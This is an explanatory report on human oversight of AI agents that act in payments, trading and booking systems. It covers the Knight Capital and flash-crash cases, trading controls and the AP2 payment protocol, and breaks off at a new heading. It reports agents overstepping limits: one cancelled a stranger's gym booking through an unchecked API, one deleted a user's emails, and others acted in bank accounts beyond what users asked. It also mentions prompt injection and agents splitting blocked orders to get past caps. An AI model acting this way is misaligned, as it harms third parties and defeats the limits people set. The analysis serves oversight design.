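# AI agents in payments, transport and cyber operations: the problem of overseeing them

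## What changes when an AI system acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps through tools that change things outside it, such as payment systems, vehicles or computers. Many of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with software that carries out what the model proposes. A chatbot can draft an email or recommend a share, while an agent can send the email and buy the share. Oversight is how people set, watch, limit, stop and correct what an agent does. Much of this happens automatically with a chatbot, because somebody usually has to read the answer and act on it before anything happens. An agent skips that step unless somebody puts it back, so it can do harm, some of it permanent, before anyone has read about its actions.

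### A place on a waiting list

A minor incident in Melbourne illustrates most of what needs defining. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, wanted a place in a popular gym class. He asked OpenClaw to get him one. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a user's email, calendar and web accounts and takes instructions over WhatsApp. Bird said the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which was carried from the BBC. The agent booked the class and also found that the gym's software would accept bookings months beyond the normal limit for members. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place,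 which moved Bird up to third. Bird told it to reverse this, but it replied that it could not add the person back.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the most detailed account of the technical reason. The booking software had an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can send to it. The API checked that a request came from the member concerned before creating a reservation or adding a name to a waiting list, but not before cancelling a reservation. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but could not put them back on. That member would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them.

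It is reasonable to question this account. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) broke the story on 10 August 2026, and later coverage relies on their reporting. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to speak to the BBC. The software supplier told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism, given what Bird's employer sells. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued a public notice on the case (ASD, 2026), but the notice cites the ABC and does not mention any investigation by the agency. The incident is a good illustration but poor evidence of how often agents behave like this.

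Reports also differ on the order of events. According to The Next Web, the agent had already cancelled the stranger's reservation, as a test of what it could do, before Bird asked about the waiting list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* puts the cancellation after his question. The order affects what counts as the agent's authorised scope, meaning the actions, targets and amounts that the person responsible has permitted. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Bird had more or less invited the result by asking for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. That argument is much weaker if the cancellation came first. In either version, Bird had not permitted the agent to cancel anyone else's place, and he could not have done so because the place was not his.

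The displaced member had neither set the task nor chosen to use an agent. User approval cannot always prevent this kind of third-party harm, because a less scrupulous user might have approved the proposed cancellation. The gym's software therefore has to provide some of the protection. It is unsettled in Australia who, if anyone, would owe the displaced member anything. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer consulted by the ABC, listed the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the booking system as candidates.

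Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can undo an action's effects, and how much money or effort that takes. It depends on who is trying. The agent could not restore the booking, but the software supplier had access to its own records and probably could have, if somebody had asked before the class took place.

### From text to action

A language model by itself only produces text. For the model to act, other software must read that text and carry out the instructions in it. This software, which programmers often call a harness, gives the model its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself.

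The user writes a goal in ordinary language, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of the available tools and the details each one needs. The model then breaks the goal into smaller steps. When a step needs a tool, the model outputs a short structured request, which in the gym case would have been the command to cancel a reservation and the reservation number. The harness recognises the format and sends the command to the booking system. Nothing outside the conversation changes until this point. The booking system returns a confirmation or an error, which the harness adds to the model's input. The model generates the next step from the whole record so far, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message or something halts it.

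This design explains several features of the gym case. The model receives a refusal as text and may respond by proposing another way to reach the same goal. Nothing in the cycle itself distinguishes a command that the booking system offers to ordinary members from one that it accepts by mistake. Because the model responds to incoming text, prompt injection is also possible, in which someone writes text that an agent will treat as an instruction and places it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page.

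The design also allows a check between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Whether there is one depends largely on settings. In Stein's analysis, autonomy in general likewise depends on how people configure a system, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask its user before risky steps, or it can run in a mode that skips the questions and carries out many steps from a single prompt. Stein cites a survey of organisations using agents, which found that 68% typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

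### Before, during and after

A person can intervene before an action, while a series of actions is under way, or once it is over.

Under prior approval, commonly called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the agent carries out an action. After the cancellation, for example, Bird had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw. It sent him the draft over WhatsApp and emailed the supplier only after he replied "Yeah, send it". The cancellation, the more harmful of the two actions, had gone ahead without his consent.

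Approval of this kind is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), the agent began deleting messages rapidly and indiscriminately. Her request left the decisions to her, but evidently nothing outside the model enforced that. The remedy that the journalist Graham Barlow proposed after the gym story has the same weakness. He now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This may well help, but it is still an instruction, which a model can fail to follow.

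A hard limit does not depend on the model's compliance, because a system that the agent cannot change enforces it. The standard example is a spending cap at the bank. The gym's API had hard limits on two of its three commands, so the agent could neither book for the stranger nor put the stranger back in the queue. The third command had no such limit. Companies have begun to sell hard limits. Arcade, which raised $60 million in June 2026, offers a layer outside the agent that checks every request against the user's permissions.

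Supervision, or "human on the loop", means the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Stepping in requires a stop mechanism, which is a way to halt one agent or a whole fleet during operation. It also requires a sensible fallback state, which is what the system does when someone stops it, or when it loses contact or cannot determine how to continue. Choosing a fallback is harder for a car in traffic than for a booking agent, which can simply do nothing.

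After the action, people can read the logs, reverse what is still reversible and compensate anyone harmed, but only if someone notices what happened. Bird learned of the cancellation because the agent mentioned it in its message.

After the gym story, the ASD advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor their actions. This advice is easy to follow for an occasional booking, but it gets harder as agents do more. Stein notes that reviewing each use of a general tool such as a web browser becomes hard work, because the same tool can fetch both necessary files and malware. A person who must approve hundreds of requests a day also becomes prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough.

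### How many agents have tools that act

Nobody has a direct count of what agents do. The closest substitute is a study of the tools that developers publish for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, carried it out with the Bank of England. The study relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Developers publish these servers openly, so outsiders can collect and count them.

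Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects described as MCP servers that at least one user had starred. He added entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers, and used two public lists to make sure no prominent server was missing. This produced 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unstarred projects and anything that wasn't a working server with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled 100 tools each, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

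Action tools rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*; Stein's full paper gives 27% as the starting point. For tools from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools matter for oversight because their names reveal little about how an agent will use them. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has one obvious use and one obvious danger, while an agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do on the web.

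The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, by the institute's count, and Stein counts 1,578 by February 2026. Many deal in cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of payment servers multiplied by about 34 and the number of published tools of all kinds by about 36. This comparison of servers with tools is rough, but it suggests that payment tools spread about as fast as the rest. Stein does find that finance has more action tools than the stakes of its occupations would predict. In other high-stakes fields, the tools tend to support less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

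Downloads are a weak measure of use, as Stein acknowledges. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, and they exclude private copies and servers that run remotely. A download records that someone installed a server, not that an agent called one of its tools, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on that server. Software development and other IT work account for about 90% of downloads, and much of that may be programmers trying things out. The "action" category also includes editing a file as well as moving money. The data support the conclusion that developers who equip agents now mostly download tools that act, whereas sixteen months earlier they mostly downloaded tools that read. They do not show that 65% of what agents do changes the outside world. The number of tools is a lower bound because the method does not cover companies'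 internal tools.

### Harm before stopping

How much damage a faulty agent does depends on a few quantities, and a simple formula keeps them apart:

harm before stopping = harm per action × actions per minute × time to stop − harm reversed afterwards

Time to stop is the period between an agent's first harmful action and its last. It includes the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the agent.

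In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A fault leads the agent to pay £40 each to customers who are owed nothing, at 30 payments a minute. The staff need 20 minutes to notice, six to decide and four to shut the agent down. In those 30 minutes it makes 900 wrong payments worth £36,000. The bank recovers a quarter of the money, so the shop loses £27,000. The table changes one arrangement at a time and keeps everything else the same.

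| Arrangement | Wrong payments | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| As described | £36,000 | £27,000 |
| A clerk approves each refund, manages two a minute and misses every error | £2,400 | £1,800 |
| Closer supervision and a better stop mechanism cut the time to stop to 10 minutes | £12,000 | £9,000 |
| The bank caps the agent's refunds at £5,000 a day | £5,000 | £3,750 |
| The bank holds every refund for an hour before releasing it | £36,000 ordered, none released | £0 |

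Even a clerk who catches nothing reduces the loss by being slow, but on ordinary days honest customers wait for refunds that the agent could have sent at once. The cap limits the loss however long the staff take to notice, although it also blocks legitimate refunds once the agent reaches it. The holding period is the most effective arrangement in the table, but only because the staff stop the agent within the hour. If they had taken three hours, two hours' worth of payments would have left the bank.

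The formula assumes that every harmful action does the same amount of damage and that the damages add up. Neither assumption holds in real cases. The formula is also of little use when a single action does all the harm. In the gym case, the agent removed one person, and the harm was complete before Bird knew of it, so no stop mechanism could have been fast enough. Prior approval or a check in the gym's API might have prevented the cancellation, but once it had happened, only reversing it could help.

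### From one agent's error to wide harm

When a stranger loses a place in a gym class, the harm is small. The worry is that similar errors by agents could spread much further. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) drew that conclusion from the gym case, warning that billions of agents may soon multiply the consequences of every loophole they find. This could happen in several ways, and the record of actual failures supports some better than others.

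Speed is the most familiar change. Software can repeat a mistake many times before a person has understood the first instance. In 2012, automated orders at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, ran for 45 minutes before anyone stopped them. In the formula, speed raises the number of actions per minute. So does the number of copies, since a thousand slow agents can do as much in a minute as one fast one. More copies may also increase the time to stop, because they may belong to different people, none of whom can halt the others' agents. It is unclear how soon this will matter outside a few industries. The Next Web, citing WIRED, points out that most people have never used an agent.

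Large numbers of agents are more worrying because there are reasons to expect common-mode failures, in which one fault makes many systems fail in the same way at the same time. Many agents run on the same few language models, so a flaw in a widely used model, or in an update to it, reaches every agent built on it. Stein argues that where such agents can act in finance or critical infrastructure, one bad update could set off correlated failures. The shared fault may also lie outside the agents. If the booking software in Melbourne also served other gyms, every agent that tried the cancel command at any of them would have found the same vulnerability. However, whoever finds a shared fault can sometimes repair it everywhere at once.

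Harm can also spread between systems that depend on each other, when one fails and deprives another of something it needs. Stein's examples are agents that flood emergency telephone lines designed for human callers, and financial agents that all withdraw deposits together and cause a bank run. In both cases, the harm of each action depends on what the other agents are doing, which the formula leaves out, and each operator might see nothing wrong with its own agent's behaviour. The evidence is thinnest for this kind of harm, as Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical and says they have not yet materialised.

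## Knight Capital, 2012: automated trading that nobody stopped for 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 involved trading software that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent or a language model. The case is still a good place to begin because it is a fully documented example of software spending a firm's money faster than its staff could react, and because the rule that US regulators applied to Knight still governs automated trading.

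The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure. The fullest account is the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

### A server that the update missed

Knight was a broker and trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm and sent them to exchanges. When necessary, the router split an order (the "parent") into smaller ones (the "children"), depending on how many shares were available. A parent order for 5,000 shares might become 25 child orders of 200 each. Knight's software therefore had to count the shares traded, so that the router would stop sending child orders once the parent was filled.

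Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

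Power Peg had been broken since 2005, when Knight moved the count of filled shares to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting the old function. Power Peg would no longer stop once an order had been filled. This did no harm for seven years because no order activated it. Then, during an update that began on 27 July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

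### From the first email to the last order

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, orders for pre-market trading caused one of Knight's internal systems to send automated emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived. Anyone who had followed up an early one would have had most of an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost Knight any money.

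When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million completed trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order.

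As the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where these came from. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router went on trading. Most of the 45 minutes before trading stopped went on diagnosis, although Knight did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router.

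The team made matters worse when it tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight now had the same fault. Going back to the previous version is a natural fallback when a new release misbehaves, since the previous version usually worked.

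By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy them back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

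The losses nearly bankrupted Knight (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and the rival firm Getco, which later merged with Knight, helped rescue it (Associated Press, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). The $12 million penalty was far smaller than the trading loss, but the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

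### The cost of each minute

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved Knight roughly $409 million. Stopping it after 20 minutes would have saved about $256 million.

Knight probably did not lose money at a steady rate. Removing the new code caused more servers to send faulty orders, so the later minutes may well have cost more than the early ones. If so, stopping early would have saved more than this estimate. The $460 million is the loss that remained after Knight had reversed what it could, by selling the unwanted shares and buying back the ones it owed. It was about 7% of the two sets of positions, which totaled $6.65 billion. Trades in listed shares can be reversed in this way, but only at the price the market offers.

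An automatically enforced limit would have stopped the trading faster than any person could. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but nothing enforced it. At an even pace, the positions would have passed that limit within the first second. If Knight's systems had instead rejected every order that would have taken the whole firm's exposure above $100 million, the router would have reached the cap in about 40 seconds. At the same 7% loss rate, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The cap would also have blocked Knight's legitimate orders until somebody dealt with the fault, a serious drawback for a firm of that size.

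Prior approval is a poor fit for this kind of trading. A person approving one trade a second would need 46 days, working nonstop, to get through 4 million. Having someone approve the 212 customer orders instead would not have caught the error, because those orders were correct and the error arose later, when the router converted them into child orders.

### Order checks, exposure caps and kill switches

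The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC had adopted it nearly two years earlier, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or that let their customers do so. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires these brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

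European law is more specific about the mechanisms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a version of which remains in force in the UK, requires "kill functionality", meaning that a trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's unexecuted orders, though this doesn't require a single button.

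The table compares these controls with what Knight had. The last three are from the European rules, which came after the failure and did not apply to Knight.

| Control | How it works | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Price check | Rejects an order priced too far from the current market | A 9.5% band, which did not cover the 212 orders because they arrived before the opening |
| Size and duplicate checks | Reject unusually large or repeated orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate ones where they left it |
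| Firm-wide exposure cap | Rejects any order that would take the firm's total over a set amount | None that could block orders |
| Execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeats, until a designated person turns it back on | No procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of unexpected trading | A monitoring screen that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
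| Kill functionality | Cancels all unexecuted orders on one decision | No clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

A simple limit on order size would probably not have saved Knight. The average execution was for about 100 shares, too small to breach any sensible limit, so the fault showed only in the total. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders in case the algorithm has gone into a loop. Such a check on the router's output would have caught the fault as soon as the total exceeded the first parent order.

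The effect of an exposure cap also depends on whether it counts gross or net exposure. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced, so its net exposure was only about $350 million, while its gross exposure was $6.65 billion. A cap on net exposure alone would have triggered much later than a cap on gross exposure, if at all.

Kill functionality only cancels orders that are still waiting for a buyer or seller, and it cannot undo a completed trade. Cancelling every waiting order would not have helped Knight for long, because the router would have kept sending new ones. The European regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market.

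Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after trading had resumed. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

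Regulators have since found weaknesses in other firms' trading controls. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, still finds firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. In Europe, a 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had pre-trade checks, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

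### The crash of 6 May 2010

Limits inside a firm are less useful when the trouble comes from many firms' programs reacting to each other. The best-known example came on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main US share indices, already down by more than 4%, fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

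The regulators traced the trigger to an investor who sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect a holding of shares against a fall. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an algorithm sold the contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then rushed to get out and volume rose to 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000.

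This design is flawed because heavy trading does not mean that buyers are plentiful. The regulators drew this lesson in a passage that Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints. They added that programs executing large orders can interact with other trading algorithms in ways that quickly drain a market of liquidity, the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much.

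By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, according to an extract from the regulators' report in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The recovery therefore did not depend on anyone stopping it. The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return, but we can't rule out from a single event that prices would have turned anyway.

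CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, responded that its controls had operated as designed and that the sales were genuine hedging. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if CME is right, the case is more troubling than Knight's in one respect, because there was no broken server for anyone to find. The investor's program ran as the investor had instructed, and the damage came from its effect on a nervous market.

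After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares whose price moves too far. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires European exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second, have mechanisms for managing volatility, and run checks before trades. Controls at the exchange work even when the firm responsible does not know that it is the cause. But a pause triggered by price can begin only after prices have moved, and a firm like Knight can lose a great deal of money before then.

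### Whether agents would sell together

AI agents that share a model might cause this kind of crash more easily, much as in Stein's example of a bank run. If agents with similar holdings use the same model to interpret the same news, they might all decide to sell at once.

The correlation between agents' decisions matters more than how many sell on average. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of selling on any given day. If they decide independently, about 50 will sell each day, and almost never more than 75. If they all make the same decision, nobody sells on 95% of days and all 1,000 sell on the rest. The average is 50 a day in both cases, but only the second is likely to overwhelm the buyers. Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where.

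There is evidence for parts of this argument. The 2010 crash showed that automated trading can drain liquidity from a large market within minutes, and Knight's failed repair showed how a fault spreads when several machines run the same code. ESMA reports that some firms now use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. ESMA gives no figures for how common this is or how many firms share a model. The claim that agents using the same model would sell together is still conjecture.

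Agents may also herd less than the argument implies. Two agents on the same model may have different instructions, data and holdings, and one whose user wants to buy cheaply may buy when one whose user fears losses sells. People panic together too, so agents should be compared with human investors and existing algorithms. Researchers could test how much agents herd by giving the same news to many simulated agents, some on one model and some on several, and measuring how closely their trades match. The results would also help predict how well trading halts would work. A halt helps when it brings in buyers, but if most participants would make the same decision again when trading resumed, it would only delay the fall.

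### Which controls would work on an AI agent

Knight's router had one way of doing its job, whereas an AI agent chooses its own methods and may try another when one is blocked. Some trading controls would work just as well on an AI agent, but others depend on the software behaving as it did in testing.

Exposure caps and limits on the number of orders should carry over best to AI agents, because they apply to the orders leaving the firm, whether a fixed rule or a language model produced them. This only holds if every order has to pass through the check and the agent cannot change the settings. ESMA already expects firms to prevent human traders from splitting a blocked order into smaller ones to get it through. An agent might well try the same thing, so for agents, limits on running totals matter even more than limits on single orders. If an agent has accounts with several brokers, each broker's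 cap covers only the trades it handles, so three caps of $1 million allow $3 million in total.

The mechanisms for stopping automated trading also apply to AI agents, but cancelling an agent's waiting orders is not enough if it can place them again. Whoever stops the agent must also withdraw its access to the market. FINRA has suggested that autonomous agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

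Checks that compare output with instructions are harder to apply to AI agents. At Knight, a program could have compared the number of shares sent to market with the number the customer ordered. If a user tells an agent to "reduce my risk before the election", there is no number to compare its trades with until somebody sets one. Agents that make purchases raise the same problem when the user describes what they want without giving an amount.

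Of the safeguards, testing before release relies most on a program behaving afterwards as it did in the test. The European Commission regulation requires firms to set out methods for testing an algorithm and to apply them before deploying or substantially updating it. At Knight, comparing the eight servers would have revealed the missing code, and testing Power Peg would have revealed the missing count. A language model can act differently when the news or the wording of a request changes, even if its files stay the same, so a passed test is weaker evidence of what it will do next. What counts as an update is also less clear. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

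Many firms will rent their models from an AI company, which may change them on its own schedule. Under the same ESMA briefing, trading firms are fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others and should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A firm can meet that condition by keeping a conventional program between the model and the exchange. The model then proposes trades, and the program applies limits that people have set and tested. The firm can still lose money on a bad proposal, but only up to an amount it has chosen in advance, and it can cut the model off without first working out what went wrong.

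## Payments made by AI agents: proving what the customer authorised

A trading firm can place its own program between a language model and the exchange, but a bank customer who gives an AI assistant a username and password has no such program, and the bank may not know that the assistant is using the account. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that several large US banks had found agents the banks had never approved working inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission. Some agents had contacted call centres or tried actions that appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked.

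The evidence for that last claim is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents were not emptying accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. One agent had called a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports establish no financial losses. Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because they don't see the instructions, and a transfer that looks odd to them may be what the customer wanted.

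### Why a bank cannot tell the customer from the agent

A correct password shows only that whoever is logging in knows it. If the customer has shared it, the bank receives the same details from the agent as it would from the customer, and records everything the agent does as the customer's activity. Banks look for other clues, such as which device is connecting, but these are of limited help. A supplier to banks, writing in Digital Transactions (2026), warns that fraud models trained on human behaviour may block legitimate agents or approve activity that the bank should have stopped. One of the experts in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* had built working agents in about ten minutes, and he doubted that his own bank would distinguish their activity from his.

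Sharing a password also lets the agent do anything the customer can do in the account. Someone who only wants help with a budget also gives the agent the ability to make transfers, and the limits on what the agent is authorised to do are then written only in a prompt.

A separate connection avoids both problems. Meta's assistant Muse reaches bank accounts through services such as Plaid, which passes financial data between banks and apps. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), many users either give Plaid their bank login or approve the connection through the bank's portal. If they use the portal, the bank can give the app its own credential, restrict what the app can do and cancel the credential without locking the customer out.

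Several firms now let agents read account data but not make payments. Citigroup permits read-only access through approved data providers, and the broker Charles Schwab is building a read-only connection using MCP, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab will enforce the read-only restriction as a hard limit through permissions on its own systems, not through MCP. Its chief executive said Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, very few for a firm with millions of customers.

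An agent with read-only access cannot buy anything. When an agent does make purchases, another of American Banker's experts says, the bank has to confirm that it is dealing with the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. The protocols that payment companies are developing do a lot to confirm the agent's identity and permission, but much less to establish what the customer meant.

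### How a signed mandate works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is the best-documented of these protocols. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the customer is away. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the basket. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase. The "trusted surface" is the screen where the customer reads and approves what the agent proposes, and it must run on ordinary code without a language model.

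AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties rely on signed documents rather than on what the agent claims. A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. AP2 calls its signed authorisations mandates. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one particular basket and payment.

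| Document | What it fixes | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates, used when the customer is away | Limits on the goods, amount and payee | The customer, or an agent provider that the others trust | Merchant for the goods; credential provider for the payment |
| Checkout | The exact basket and price | Merchant | Merchant, against what it originally offered |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Approval of that basket | The customer or a trusted agent provider; the agent if the customer is away | Merchant |
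| Closed Payment Mandate | Approval of the payment for that basket | As for the closed Checkout Mandate | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Receipts | Acceptance or refusal | Merchant for the basket; payment processor for the payment | Whoever examines a dispute |

Both closed mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the merchant's signed checkout. The hash links the documents, so if someone attaches the payment approval to a different basket, the fingerprints no longer match and the payment should fail. When the customer is away, the open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use the mandate.

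In a dispute, an examiner recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the limits. If everything matches, the documents can show what limits the signer approved, what the merchant offered and which key approved the basket. A bank can learn far less from a login with a shared password. But a signature proves only that someone used a particular key, and a thief may have stolen it. If the agent's provider signed on the customer's behalf, the proof of consent also depends on the company whose agent is in dispute. The mandates also don't show that the goods arrived. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft proposal to the body that sets internet standards, would therefore add separate evidence of delivery and settlement.

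The card networks are working on similar schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments, according to a DEV Community post. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, have both gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. It adds that Visa has connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT. A customer who pays by card can also use the network's dispute process, through which the customer's bank can reclaim money from the merchant's bank. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, have no such process. An agent that controls a stablecoin wallet can pay within seconds, and usually only the recipient can send the money back, although some issuers can freeze tokens.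 AP2 works with any payment instrument, so a stablecoin payment could have the same mandates as a card payment, but those mandates might prove exactly what went wrong without giving anyone the power to reverse the payment.

### Running shoes under £120 by Friday

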